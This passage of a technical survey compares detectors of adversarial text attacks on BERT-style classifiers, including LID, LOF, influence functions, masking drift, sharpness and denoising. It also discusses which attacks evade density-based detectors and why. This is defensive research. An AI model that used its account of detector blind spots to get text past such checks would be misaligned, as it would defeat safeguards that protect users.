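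For each class, LAROUSSE makes 10,000 cuts through the 768-dimensional embedding space. For each cut, it draws 32 training embeddings and projects them onto a random direction, which reduces each to a single number. It places the cut at random within the middle half of their range and records the share of the 32 on each side. To score a new text, it projects the text's embedding $z$ onto all 10,000 directions and averages the shares on $z$'s side of each cut. This average is the text's depth, and a low depth is suspicious. The method doesn't invert a matrix or assume that the class is Gaussian. Colombo and colleagues fix its settings, such as the number of cuts, in advance because the result depends little on them.

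### Estimating dimension from distances

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) drops the idea of a class centre and estimates how many directions the data fill around a point. The method rests on how volume grows. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 8. In $m$ dimensions the factor is $2^m$, so by counting how quickly neighbours accumulate as the radius grows, one can work backwards to $m$. Formally, if $F(r)$ is the probability that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $z$, then

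$$\mathrm{LID}(z) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}.$$

Nobody knows $F$ exactly, so detectors estimate LID from the distances $r_1 \leq \ldots \leq r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, use the estimate

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(z) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

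Here are two cases with four neighbours each.

| Distances to the neighbours | Average of $\log(r_i/r_k)$ | Estimated LID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | −0.289 | 3.5 |
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.98, 1.0 | −0.044 | 22.6 |

The farthest neighbour is equally distant in both cases, but the estimates differ more than sixfold because the distances in the second case are nearly equal. Near-equal distances suggest a high dimension because a high-dimensional ball has almost all its volume near the surface. If data fill a ball evenly in $m$ dimensions, the share within half the radius is $(1/2)^m$, which is a quarter in two dimensions but about one in a million in twenty. A point in twenty dimensions therefore has hardly any close neighbours, and most of its neighbours are at nearly the same distance. For evenly spread data, the average logarithm is roughly $-1/m$, so the formula gives roughly $m$.

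The estimates run high with so few neighbours. The last term compares the farthest neighbour with itself, so it always equals zero. Leaving it out and dividing by 3 instead of 4 would lower the estimates to 2.6 and 17.0. The bias shrinks as $k$ grows.

LID uses only ratios of distances, so multiplying every distance by ten leaves it unchanged. It can therefore differ between points whose neighbourhoods are equally dense. In a two-dimensional example from Ma and colleagues, a normal point and an adversarial one each have 50 neighbours within the same radius and at the same average distance, but the estimated LID is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

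A point can also have a high LID estimate because it is isolated, even if the data fill few dimensions. Suppose $z$ lies far from a small cluster, and its four nearest neighbours are in a straight line at distances 9.7, 9.8, 9.9 and 10. The estimate is about 66, although a line has one dimension, because the distances are nearly equal. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2021) treats LID as a sign that a point is an outlier. It derives lower and upper bounds on the LID of a point that an attacker has moved, and finds that the bounds, especially the lower one, rise with the distance moved. This supports using LID to detect large displacements, but a small edit may still not stand out from the natural variation among clean texts.

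Ma and colleagues' explanation assumes that normal images lie near low-dimensional surfaces within the space of all possible images. An attacker who can alter every pixel pushes an image slightly off its surface. The image's neighbours then come from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions. An attacker who swaps words has far less freedom, so the explanation does not necessarily apply to text.

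### Comparing a point with its neighbours

A density score based on absolute distances treats every sparse region as suspicious, even if all the texts there are widely spaced. The local outlier factor (LOF) instead compares the spacing around $z$ with the spacing around its neighbours. Omar and Sukthankar, in *Text-Defend*, apply it to text after reducing the embeddings with kernel PCA, with $k = 20$. The calculation has four steps:

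1. For each embedding $x$, find $D_k(x)$, the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour.
2. For each neighbour $y$ of $x$, compute the reachability distance $R_k(x,y) = \max(d(x,y),\, D_k(y))$. This is the ordinary distance $d$, except that it cannot fall below $y$'s own neighbourhood radius, which stops a few very close pairs from dominating.
3. Average the reachability distances over the neighbours to get $A_k(x)$, a measure of how sparse the area around $x$ is.
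4. Divide $A_k(x)$ by $A_k(y)$ for each neighbour $y$, and average the ratios. The result is the LOF.

If the average reachability distance is 0.6 for a text and 0.2 for each of its neighbours, the text's LOF is 3, which means it lies in a much sparser region than they do. If its neighbours also average 0.6, its LOF is 1 and it is not an outlier. Omar and Sukthankar report a threshold of 0.5, which cannot apply directly to this ratio because it would flag nearly every text. The threshold may refer to a setting in the software library they used.

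Their detection rates are also unsafe to rely on. Eight of the nine figures they report for LOF with BERT on news items are identical to the figures Yoo and colleagues report for the unrepaired Gaussian on film reviews under different attacks. This doesn't affect how LOF itself works, since it is a standard algorithm.

### Neighbours and influential examples

Nearest neighbours are the training texts closest to an input in the embedding space. Other training texts may have more influence on the model's prediction. *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples* (Tonni and Dras, 2023) adapts a method for detecting adversarial images to text. The method, Nearest Neighbour Influence Functions (NNIF), compares an input's nearest neighbours with the training texts that most influence the prediction. It assumes that the two groups overlap for normal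 inputs and diverge for adversarial ones.

An influence function estimates what would happen to the model's loss on a test text if one training text had counted slightly more during training. (The loss is the penalty that training tries to minimize, and it is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability.) For a training text $x$, a test text $t$ and model parameters $\theta$, it is

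$$I(x,t) = -\nabla_\theta L(t,\theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(x,\theta).$$

The two gradients $\nabla_\theta L$ show how a small change in the parameters would affect the loss on each text. The Hessian $H$ describes how the average training loss curves, and therefore how far the parameters would move if $x$ were given more weight. If the value is negative, giving $x$ more weight would lower the loss on $t$, so $x$ is helpful; if it is positive, $x$ is harmful.

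NNIF computes this influence for a random sample of 6,000 training texts and picks the 500 most helpful and the 500 most harmful. It then ranks the sample by distance from $t$ in the embedding space and records the rank and distance of each of the 1,000 influential texts. A logistic regression, which is a simple classifier, learns from known attacks how to weigh the resulting 2,000 numbers.

These ranks are hard to interpret by eye. In one attack that NNIF detected, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the three most helpful training texts ranked 2,185th, 4,956th and 5,473rd among the neighbours. In an attack it missed, they ranked 2,373rd, 4,706th and 925th. Accuracy on text generally rose as Tonni and Dras included more influential examples, whereas about 30 had often been enough for images. Computing influence takes so much computation that they limited their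 tests to 10,000 texts.

### Local scores and class-wide scores

| Score | What the detector compares | Suspicious result | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, RDE | $z$ with the mean and covariance of a class | Large distance, low density | Whole class |
| Halfspace-mass depth | $z$'s side of random cuts with the data of a class | Low depth | Whole class |
| LID | The distances from $z$ to its neighbours with one another | High estimate | Local |
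| LOF | The spacing around $z$ with the spacing around its neighbours | Well above 1 | Local |
| NNIF | Influential training texts with nearest neighbours | Learned from examples | Both |

Local and class-wide scores can give conflicting results for the same text. Suppose negative reviews form two clusters, complaints about acting and complaints about plot. A single Gaussian fitted to the class has its peak in the empty gap between them, so an embedding there would be scored as highly typical although no training text lies nearby. Halfspace-mass depth has the same weakness. A local score would mark the embedding as unusual because its neighbours are all far away.

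The opposite error arises when a text lies well within the positive reviews but the model labels it negative. LID and LOF, as defined above, ignore labels, so they would not flag a text in a well-populated neighbourhood, but its density score for the predicted class would be very low. A detector can combine the two ideas by searching for neighbours only among training texts that carry the predicted label. MDRE, another detector in Tonni and Dras's comparison, does this by measuring the distance to the nearest such text in each of four language models and training a classifier on the distances.

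### Which layer to use

Any of these scores could use the embedding from any of BERT's layers, but later layers usually separate adversarial inputs from clean ones better. A successful attack must move the final output across the decision boundary, but it need not move the embedding far at an early layer. Colombo and colleagues measured how far, on average, the clean embeddings at each layer would have to move to match the adversarial ones. The last layers separated the two groups best, though the best single layer varied with the dataset. Ma and colleagues found that, in an image classifier with 26 steps from input to output, LID beat chance only in the steps near the end.

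A detector can also combine scores from several layers. The 2018 image detector computes a Mahalanobis score at each layer and trains a logistic regression to weight them. When Tonni and Dras tried this on long film reviews with character-level edits, accuracy rose from 59.7% with only the layer before the output to 91.7% with all the layers. Guessing would have given about 50%. The drawback is that learning the weights requires adversarial examples.

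A single layer can work better than it did for Tonni and Dras, whose single-layer accuracy was 59.7%. Yoo and colleagues' unrepaired Gaussian, on one layer of BERT, reached an AUROC of 0.902 against the same type of attack on the same dataset, which normally goes with much higher accuracy. Tonni and Dras measured distance to the nearest class instead of the predicted one, and they had added two layers to BERT. Either difference may explain the gap.

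### How the reference sample and $k$ change the result

Local scores depend heavily on which training texts are available as neighbours. In the first LID example, the distances were 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0. If the reference sample happened to omit the closest text and the next neighbour were at 1.1, the distances would become 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the estimate would rise from 3.5 to 5.3 for the same input.

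To save time, Ma and colleagues looked for neighbours in random batches of 100 normal images, with $k$ set to 20 or 30. Each neighbourhood therefore included at least a fifth of the batch, but the estimator assumes a small neighbourhood, as Weerasinghe and colleagues point out. Ma and colleagues accept that the estimate is unstable at this batch size but argue that their detector compensates by training a classifier on the estimates from all the layers. Batches of 1,000 improved detection. The LID values in such a detector are better understood as useful features than as measurements of dimension. They also can't be compared freely across papers, because different estimators capture different aspects of dimensionality, as *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns.

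A small $k$ makes the score erratic, but a large one includes points from regions that have little to do with the input. In the first LID example, the estimate is 5.9 from the two nearest distances, 3.6 from the nearest three and 3.5 from all four. Tonni and Dras tested values of $k$ from 10 to 40, along with 100 and 1,000, when they used LID as a baseline for text.

The reference sample also has to be free of adversarial texts. Omar and Sukthankar use LOF to filter a training set that already contains some, and they warn that an attacker could add a cluster of similar ones. Each would then have close neighbours and look normal to LOF.

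### Why a score on the logits is close to confidence

A detector can also treat the logits as a very short embedding. A two-class model has two logits. The gap between them determines the confidence, so the only other information is their overall level. If that level varies little from text to text, any score computed on the logits is mostly a function of confidence. A geometric score can still differ from a confidence score, because a Gaussian fitted to the logits would flag unusually large gaps as well as unusually small ones. But if clean negative reviews often have gaps as large as that of the "spotless" review, neither score would flag it. With four classes, the logits contain three independent gaps, which confidence reduces to one number, so a geometric score can use information that confidence discards.

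A similar link exists one layer earlier, but it is looser. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the Mahalanobis detector to a classical result about Gaussian classes. If two equally common classes share a covariance matrix, then

$$\log\frac{p(1 \mid z)}{p(2 \mid z)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_2(z) - M_1(z)\right).$$

The squared terms cancel, so the right-hand side is linear in $z$ and the probabilities take the softmax form that neural classifiers use. Under these assumptions, confidence depends only on the difference between the two squared distances. An embedding with squared distances of 700 and 720 gets a confidence of 99.995%, and so does one with 2,700 and 2,720, although it is much farther from both classes. A density score on the full embedding also reflects how far the embedding is from both classes.

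The choice of layer therefore affects what a comparison between geometry and confidence can show. Colombo and colleagues computed both of their scores on BERT's last-layer embedding and again on its logits. At a 90% detection rate, switching to the logits cut the Mahalanobis detector's false-alarm rate from 49.7% to 32.3%, but raised that of halfspace-mass depth from 32.1% to 35.8%. The Mahalanobis detector may have improved partly because there are only two or four logits, so their covariance matrix is easy to estimate. Its better result is weak evidence that geometry helps, because the logits are closer to confidence than the embedding is. The same caution applies to LID in Ma and colleagues' image classifier, where it separated attacks best when computed on the softmax output, which is the list of class probabilities.

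## Does adversarial text have unusual local structure?

Adversarial text does have unusual local structure on average, at least when the attack succeeds. Successful adversarial texts tend to have higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than clean ones and to lie farther from comparable training texts, and their embeddings move more when a word is removed. The cause is less clear, because a successful attack usually leaves odd wording and a prediction that would easily flip back. Either could make an embedding look unusual, even if adversarial text had no distinctive structure of its own.

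### From images to text

Ma and colleagues (2018) found that adversarial images had higher local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) than normal ones, and built a detector on the difference. But Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, reported that how well LID detects adversarial images depends on the victim model's confidence, and that it stopped working on images made to fool one network and then given to another. High LID may therefore come partly from the attacker's search against a particular model, not only from the altered pixels.

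Liu, Dras and Zhang (2022), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations*, adapted LID to text. Their victim model was BERT, which they trained separately on long film reviews (IMDB) and on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They ran three attacks:

- The typo attack made random character edits until the label flipped.
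- The word-swap attack used a genetic search over synonyms.
- The back-translation attack translated the text into other languages and back.

They kept only successful attacks and paired each with its original, so guessing would be right half the time.

For each text, they estimated LID at each of BERT's 12 layers, then trained a logistic regression on 80% of the data to weigh the 12 estimates. They also tested MDRE, the detector that combines nearest-neighbour distances from four language models. Tonni and Dras later reran both on 10,000 texts alongside NNIF, their detector based on influential training examples. The table gives detection accuracy in per cent.

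| Data and attack | LID | MDRE | LID, rerun | MDRE, rerun | NNIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, typos | 91.4 | 91.9 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 100.0 |
| IMDB, word swaps | 84.1 | 75.6 | 67.5 | 70.3 | 89.9 |
| IMDB, back-translation | 90.9 | 95.1 | – | – | – |
| MultiNLI, typos | 73.3 | 70.2 | 70.4 | 68.7 | 74.5 |
| MultiNLI, word swaps | 58.5 | 63.2 | 58.4 | 62.3 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI, back-translation | 61.5 | 68.1 | – | – | – |

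LID averaged about 77% in the original tests, but Liu and colleagues note that it had mostly reached about 90% or more on images. The best results came from heavily damaged texts. The typo attack could make up to 256 edits to a film review, and one of the paper's examples begins "TZyTis is a sotry of two misifts". On MultiNLI's word swaps, LID did little better than guessing. The clean test sentences there came from different sources than the training sentences, so many probably looked unusual too.

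The rerun gave lower figures throughout. Tonni and Dras attribute MDRE's drop to the smaller training set. But a logistic regression on four distances has only five parameters, and 8,000 examples should be plenty to fit them. Some other difference between the studies therefore probably contributed.

Most of NNIF's perfect score on IMDB typos seems to come from the influence functions, so it is weaker evidence of unusual geometry than it appears. Using 1,000 originals and their attacked versions, Tonni and Dras tested whether a classifier could tell the training texts nearest to the original from those nearest to the attacked version. It was only about 56% accurate on every dataset and attack. With the most influential training texts instead of the nearest ones, accuracy rose to 78% for IMDB's word swaps and 69% for its typos. An attack therefore seems to change which training texts matter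 to the prediction more than which ones are nearby. But they ran this test on a two-dimensional projection of the embeddings, which can distort distances.

### How far apart are the two groups?

In *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, Dang and Ma (2025) argue that clean and adversarial embeddings are separable. They attacked a BERT classifier for short film reviews (SST-2) with TextFooler and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, where the clean and attacked embeddings formed visibly different clusters. They then used three measures to compare the distance between all clean and all attacked embeddings with a baseline, the distance between random halves of the clean embeddings of one class. The clean-to-attacked distance was 1.6, 3.7 or 12 times the baseline, depending on the measure.

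Part of this difference may come from the flipped labels. The Wasserstein distance, one of the measures used, between clean and attacked embeddings was 88.9 within one class and 56.3 within the other, but only 30.8 with the classes pooled. This pattern would be expected if Dang and Ma grouped the reviews by true label, because a successful attack moves a review towards the opposite class. Each class then changes a lot, while the pooled embeddings change less.

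Dang and Ma also found that mean LID was 23.74 for clean texts and 28.20 for attacked ones, with a p-value of about $10^{-42}$. The means almost certainly differ, but this doesn't show that a detector could tell individual texts apart. If each group had about 1,800 texts, roughly the size of SST-2's test set, the gap would be a little under half a standard deviation. If the distributions were also bell-shaped, LID alone would have an AUROC of about 0.63. The LID estimates also depend on the reference sample. The clean means within the two classes were 23.67 and 21.75, both below the overall clean mean of 23.74, which is possible only if Dang and Ma re-estimated LID within each class.

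Dang and Ma's defence uses this separation. It learns the density of clean embeddings, flags any embedding whose density is too low, and moves it along a shortest path back to the clean region before classifying it. TextFooler cut accuracy on SST-2 to 6.1% without the defence and to 52.6% with it, and the defended model's accuracy on clean text stayed at 92.7%. The geometry was evidently useful, although TextFooler still fooled the defended model on over two-fifths of the reviews it normally classifies correctly. Dang and Ma report accuracy after correction but not detection rates, so their results do not show how many attacks the density threshold caught.

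### Masking words and measuring the drift

Another kind of evidence concerns stability. Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS), which Tuck and Verma presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, measures how far a text's embedding moves when one of its words is hidden. It works as follows:

1. Compute the text's embedding $z$.
2. Rank the words by importance. The best-performing version measures how strongly the loss for the predicted label responds to small changes in each word's input vector.
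3. Replace each of the 20 most important words with a mask symbol, one at a time, and compute the new embedding $z_k$.
4. Record the drift as a cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two embeddings:

$$s_k = 1 - \frac{z \cdot z_k}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert z_k \rVert}.$$

5. Pass the drift and importance scores, in word order, to a small recurrent network that has learned from labelled examples to tell attacked texts from clean ones.

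In the paper's example, an attacker changes "awful" to "terrible" in "The film was severely awful". Masking "awful" in the original gives a drift of 0.014 (an angle of about 10 degrees), and masking "terrible" in the attacked version gives 0.028 (about 14 degrees).

Tuck and Verma tested three attacks on two victim models, RoBERTa and the newer DeBERTa, using IMDB, Yelp restaurant reviews and AG News items. The attacks were TextFooler, DeepWordBug and BERT-Attack, which like BAE uses a language model to suggest replacements. They also tried four ways of choosing which words to mask, including at random. On average, attacked texts drifted 1.89 times as much as clean ones, and they drifted more in 88.9% of the experiments. Each experiment averages over many texts, so this does not mean that 88.9% of attacked texts were unusually unstable.

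With the loss-based ranking, the detector averaged 88.5% accuracy over the 18 combinations of dataset, attack and victim model. Its lowest accuracy was 75.5%, for BERT-Attack against DeBERTa on IMDB. Masking five words worked almost as well as masking 50.

Tuck and Verma also trained the detector in one setting and tested it in another. Its F1 score was usually similar in both.

| Training setting | New setting | F1 in training setting | F1 in new setting |
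|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.883 | 0.878 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.902 | 0.855 |
| TextFooler | DeepWordBug | 0.904 | 0.915 |
| TextFooler | BERT-Attack | 0.904 | 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack | TextFooler | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | 0.844 | 0.862 |
| DeepWordBug | TextFooler | 0.943 | 0.875 |
| DeepWordBug | BERT-Attack | 0.943 | 0.649 |
| RoBERTa | DeBERTa | 0.886 | 0.827 |
| DeBERTa | RoBERTa | 0.852 | 0.880 |

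The exception is the detector trained on DeepWordBug and tested on BERT-Attack. Its F1 of 0.649 is slightly worse than the 0.667 that flagging every text would give if half the test texts were adversarial. Tuck and Verma attribute the drop to DeepWordBug being a weaker attack. The detector may also have learned to recognize misspellings, which BERT-Attack doesn't produce. Either way, a detector can't rely on all attacks sharing one pattern.

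### What random masking implies

Drift was nearly as high when the masked words were chosen at random (a ratio of 1.88) as when they were chosen by the loss-based ranking (1.93). Tuck and Verma conclude that instability is an intrinsic property of adversarial examples and doesn't depend on how the words are ranked.

The result also suggests that the instability extends beyond the edited words. Suppose an attacker edited one word in five, and masking an edited word caused twice the usual drift while masking any other word caused the usual amount. Random masking would then give a ratio of about 1.2. A ratio of 1.88 means that masking the unedited words must also have moved the embedding more than usual. The "terrible" example, in which only the edited word has a high drift, therefore seems unusual.

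Detection accuracy still depended on which words were masked. Averaged over the 18 combinations, it was 77.5% with random masking, 79.1% with a ranking based on the model's attention weights, 84.6% with a mixture of attention and gradients, and 88.5% with the loss-based ranking. For word-level attacks, detection was generally better when the ranking placed the words edited by the attack near the top, but there was no such relationship for DeepWordBug.

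Some of the advantage of the loss-based ranking may come from the victim model's confidence. The loss for the predicted label is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the confidence. With two classes and a gap $g$ between the logits, its gradient with respect to an input vector $v$ is

$$\nabla_v(-\log p) = -(1-p)\,\nabla_v\, g.$$

If the logits are equally sensitive to the input in two texts, the importance scores will be 45 times as large at 55% confidence as at 99%. The recurrent network receives these scores along with the drift, and the extended version of Tuck and Verma's paper describes scaling them by values from the whole training set, which would preserve that difference. The loss-based version of GPS is therefore not a purely geometric detector. The mixed ranking lacks the factor $1-p$ and still beat random masking by seven points, so confidence can't explain the whole gain.

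### Sharpness and universal perturbations

Stability can also be tested without removing any words. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, add a small vector $\delta$ to the input vectors and search for the one that raises the loss most. The sharpness of an input is that largest increase:

$$S(x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \epsilon} \; L(x+\delta, \hat{y}) - L(x, \hat{y}),$$

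where $\hat{y}$ is the label that the victim model predicted for the unchanged text, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of $\delta$. The search takes repeated steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A fixed step size gets closer to the maximum for some texts than for others, which makes their scores hard to compare, so the researchers shrink the steps until every text reaches a similar level of convergence. This adjustment raised the AUROC for BERT-Attack on SST-2 from 0.811 to 0.954.

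Adversarial texts were much sharper than clean ones. Sharpness detected TextFooler attacks on BERT with an AUROC of 0.928 on SST-2, 0.960 on IMDB and 0.988 on AG News. But a low-confidence prediction will look sharp even if the model responds to the input normally. Suppose $\delta$ reduces the gap between two logits by 1. The loss then rises by about 0.017 at 99% confidence and by about 0.57 at 55%, over 30 times as much.

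*On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2023) introduces UAPAD, a detector that uses the same vector to test every text. The vector is a universal adversarial perturbation, meaning that adding it flips a model's predictions on most inputs. To find it without the victim model's training data, Gao, Dou and colleagues take texts from an unrelated dataset and adjust their input vectors until the model is at least 85% confident about each. They then search for a vector of fixed length that raises the loss on all of them together. To check a new text, UAPAD runs the victim model once normally and once with half of this vector added, and flags the text if the label changes.

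UAPAD's accuracy on successful attacks was between 81% and 87% on the two film-review datasets and between 94% and 96% on AG News. Because the two runs can happen in parallel, checking 1,500 SST-2 texts took 3.58 seconds, compared with 3.42 seconds for ordinary classification. Attacked texts usually changed label at a lower perturbation strength than clean ones, and about 3% of texts never changed label. Like sharpness, this test partly measures how close a text is to the decision boundary.

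### Closeness to the boundary

Zheng and colleagues give two reasons why attacked texts should lie near the decision boundary. Training lowers the loss on ordinary examples, which pushes those examples away from the boundary, and attack programs stop as soon as the label flips. Closeness to the boundary could account for most of the evidence above. A trained classifier tends to gather the texts it is confident about into compact groups. A text between the groups has fewer close neighbours, and hiding any word, edited or not, could move it towards one group or the other.

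Liu and colleagues aimed all their attacks at one copy of BERT, but they also gave the attacked texts to other models, including a second BERT trained with a different random seed. The table shows the results for IMDB in per cent, along with how well MDRE worked when it measured distances only in RoBERTa.

| Attack | Second BERT labels correctly | RoBERTa labels correctly | Detection accuracy, RoBERTa distances |
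|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 36.6 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Word swaps | 70.0 | 87.1 | 66.5 |
| Back-translation | 18.3 | 32.2 | 92.9 |

Simply retraining BERT made 70% of the successful word swaps fail. Most of them must have depended on the exact position of the first model's decision boundary, as one would expect if they had only just crossed it. Most back-translated reviews fooled every model, possibly because the translation had changed their meaning.

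The detection figures fit the boundary explanation less well, because word swaps depended most on the first model's boundary yet were the hardest to detect. Disagreement between the models also fits the figures poorly. MDRE finds the nearest training review with the label that the attacked BERT wrongly predicted, and RoBERTa may place the text far from such reviews if it still labels the text correctly. Word swaps should then have been easy to detect, since RoBERTa labelled 87.1% of them correctly. The distances more likely reflect how heavily the attack rewrote the text.

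Nor do all attacks stop near the boundary. The one that produced the "spotless" review went far past it.

### Rare words and unnatural text

Attackers often replace common words with rarer ones. In examples from Liu and colleagues, "terrible", which occurs 8.6 million times according to a list of English word frequencies, becomes "horrific", which occurs 1.0 million times. "Kids" becomes "youngstars", which isn't on the list. A model has had less chance to learn how to represent rare words, so these words could produce unusual embeddings even if the label never changed. However, many substitutes are fairly common, such as "regarded", which replaces "considered" and occurs 6.9 million times.

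The text as a whole may also read unnaturally. Liu and colleagues tested this with a language model's probability scores, which detected attacks no better than chance. This result is only weak evidence against the explanation, because they multiplied all the word probabilities without adjusting for length, so the score mostly measured how long the text was. Yoo and colleagues found that GPT-2 perplexity, which does adjust for length, caught about half of TextFooler's attacks on IMDB.

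Comparing attacks is more informative. Tuck and Verma report detection accuracies for GPS and for their own run of the sharpness detector. The table gives these accuracies in per cent, averaged over three datasets and two victim models.

| Attack | GPS | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | 92.9 | 84.9 |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 89.4 | 87.0 |
| BERT-Attack (words that suit the context) | 83.2 | 85.1 |

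GPS did worse as the edits became more natural, while sharpness hardly changed. GPS therefore probably responds partly to odd wording, while sharpness probably responds mostly to something else, such as closeness to the boundary. If so, "unstable" describes at least two properties, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Can attacks lie among ordinary texts?

All these detectors rely on the assumption that attacked texts fall outside the region where clean texts lie. Researchers often describe that region as a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2023) argue in *CASN* that attacked texts can lie so close to the manifold that density scores cannot separate them from clean ones.

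The idea comes from work on images. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir and Melamed (2021) propose that training first pulls the decision boundary very close to the image manifold, then pushes shallow dimples into it so that each training image ends up on the correct side. In their account, an attacker can then cross the boundary by moving an image a tiny distance off the manifold, so ordinary adversarial images lie very near the manifold but not on it. They treat attacks that stay on the manifold as a separate case with very different properties.

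An adversarial text could stay on the data manifold. BERT misclassifies some unedited SST-2 sentences, so some ordinary text already lies on the wrong side of the decision boundary. If an attacker rewrote a review as another sentence of this kind with the same meaning, its density score would not be unusual.

Bao and colleagues support their argument with results on the tightened version of TextFooler. On AG News, Yoo and colleagues' density detector, RDE, had an AUROC of 0.923 against ordinary TextFooler and 0.670 against the tightened version. Bao and colleagues attribute the drop to the tightened attack producing better adversarial texts, which overlap with clean ones. In Zheng and colleagues' AG News tests, the AUROC of sharpness fell similarly, from 0.988 to 0.728.

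Failed attacks may explain much of this. Bao and colleagues include them in their main results, and in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark the tightened attack failed on 95% of news items. Zheng and colleagues say they tested only successful attacks, but at a 5% success rate, the 2,000 attacks in their AG News test would have taken about 40,000 attempts. Their figures for RDE under the tightened attack also match Bao and colleagues' exactly on SST-2 and AG News. Both sets of results may therefore include many texts that barely differ from the originals and never fooled the model. If so, the low scores are weak evidence about where successful attacks lie.

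Bao and colleagues' own detector, CASN, is designed to find texts that lie slightly off the manifold. They train a network to remove random noise from clean embeddings. CASN then adds noise to an incoming text's embedding, removes it step by step, and measures how far the embedding moves in the process. Attacked texts should move farther as the network pulls them towards the clean region. CASN's AUROC against the tightened TextFooler was 0.891 on SST-2, 0.997 on IMDB and 0.958 on AG News. If these figures are reliable, most of the attacked texts lie near the manifold but not on it.

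There are reasons to be cautious about CASN's results, though. It scored 0.999 on AG News under BAE, an attack that failed on 86% of news items in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. The attacked texts may differ from clean ones by only a word or two, so the near-perfect score could come from a difference in how the researchers prepared the two groups, such as formatting. CASN also depends on an extra training step that pushes the classes apart. Without that step, its AUROC on AG News fell from 0.969 to 0.227. Attacked texts then usually moved less than clean ones, which the theory does not predict.

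### Controls that would separate the explanations

Text from a successful attack is usually both close to the decision boundary and oddly worded, but a researcher can find or make texts that have only one of these properties. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a geometric or stability score.

| Text | If closeness to the boundary is the cause | If odd wording is the cause |
|---|---|---|
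| Random synonym swaps, confidence still high | Normal | Unusual |
| Unedited text, low confidence | Unusual | Normal |
| Failed attack that left confidence high | Normal | Unusual |
| Successful attack, high confidence in the wrong label | Normal | Unusual |

If attacks have a structure of their own, successful ones should look more unusual than both randomly edited texts and clean texts that the model classifies with the same confidence.

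The random swaps should use the same synonym lists as the attack and change the same number of words, but they should not be chosen to fool the model. None of the main experiments described here makes this comparison. Dang and Ma's baseline compares two halves of the clean data, which measures how much clean texts differ from one another but not the effect of harmless edits. Tuck and Verma's random masking changes which words the detector tests, not which words were edited.

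Liu and colleagues nearly had such a control. Their typo attack chose words at random and kept adding errors until the label flipped or the attack reached its limit. It succeeded on 12,299 of the 23,226 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified correctly. The other 10,927 were full of random typos, but BERT still classified them correctly. The researchers followed usual practice and discarded these reviews. If their LID had been as high as that of the successful attacks, it would have shown that the detector was recognizing typos.

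Some studies include failed attacks but pool them with successful ones. When Gao and colleagues added failed attacks, their detector's accuracy was 2.5 to 8.1 points lower for all nine combinations of dataset and attack. The cause is uncertain because most of their figures for rival detectors in that test match Zheng and colleagues' figures for successful attacks on RoBERTa, although Gao and colleagues say they attacked BERT.

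Matching on confidence requires no new attacks. For each attacked text, the researcher picks a clean text on which the victim model is equally confident and compares their LID, density or drift. None of the main experiments above includes this comparison either. Clean texts on which the model has low confidence are scarce, so the researcher would need a large pool of clean texts to match low-confidence attacks. Attacks that leave the model highly confident, like the "spotless" review, are easier to match because the model is also highly confident about most ordinary reviews. Any difference between those pairs could not be due to closeness to the decision boundary.

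## What does the model's confidence reveal about an attack?

The victim model's output probabilities show how close the two leading labels are, so a detector may not need embeddings to find texts near the decision boundary. The detector can simply flag uncertain predictions. This needs no extra queries but misses any attack that ends in a confident wrong label. Alternatively, it can change some words and measure how far the probability of the predicted label moves. This confidence shift exposes some of these attacks too, but measuring it takes more queries and works only if the detector changes the right words.

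### Reading confidence once

Let $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ be the probabilities of the two most likely classes. Three simple scores are

$$\text{maximum probability} = p_{(1)}, \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}, \qquad \text{entropy} = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

A low maximum, a low margin or a high entropy is suspicious. With two classes, the choice between them makes no difference. The margin is then $2p_{(1)} - 1$, and entropy falls steadily as $p_{(1)}$ rises from 0.5 to 1, so all three scores put texts in the same order. With four classes they can disagree, as in these two invented news items:

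| Item | Class probabilities | Maximum | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55, 0.43, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.24 |

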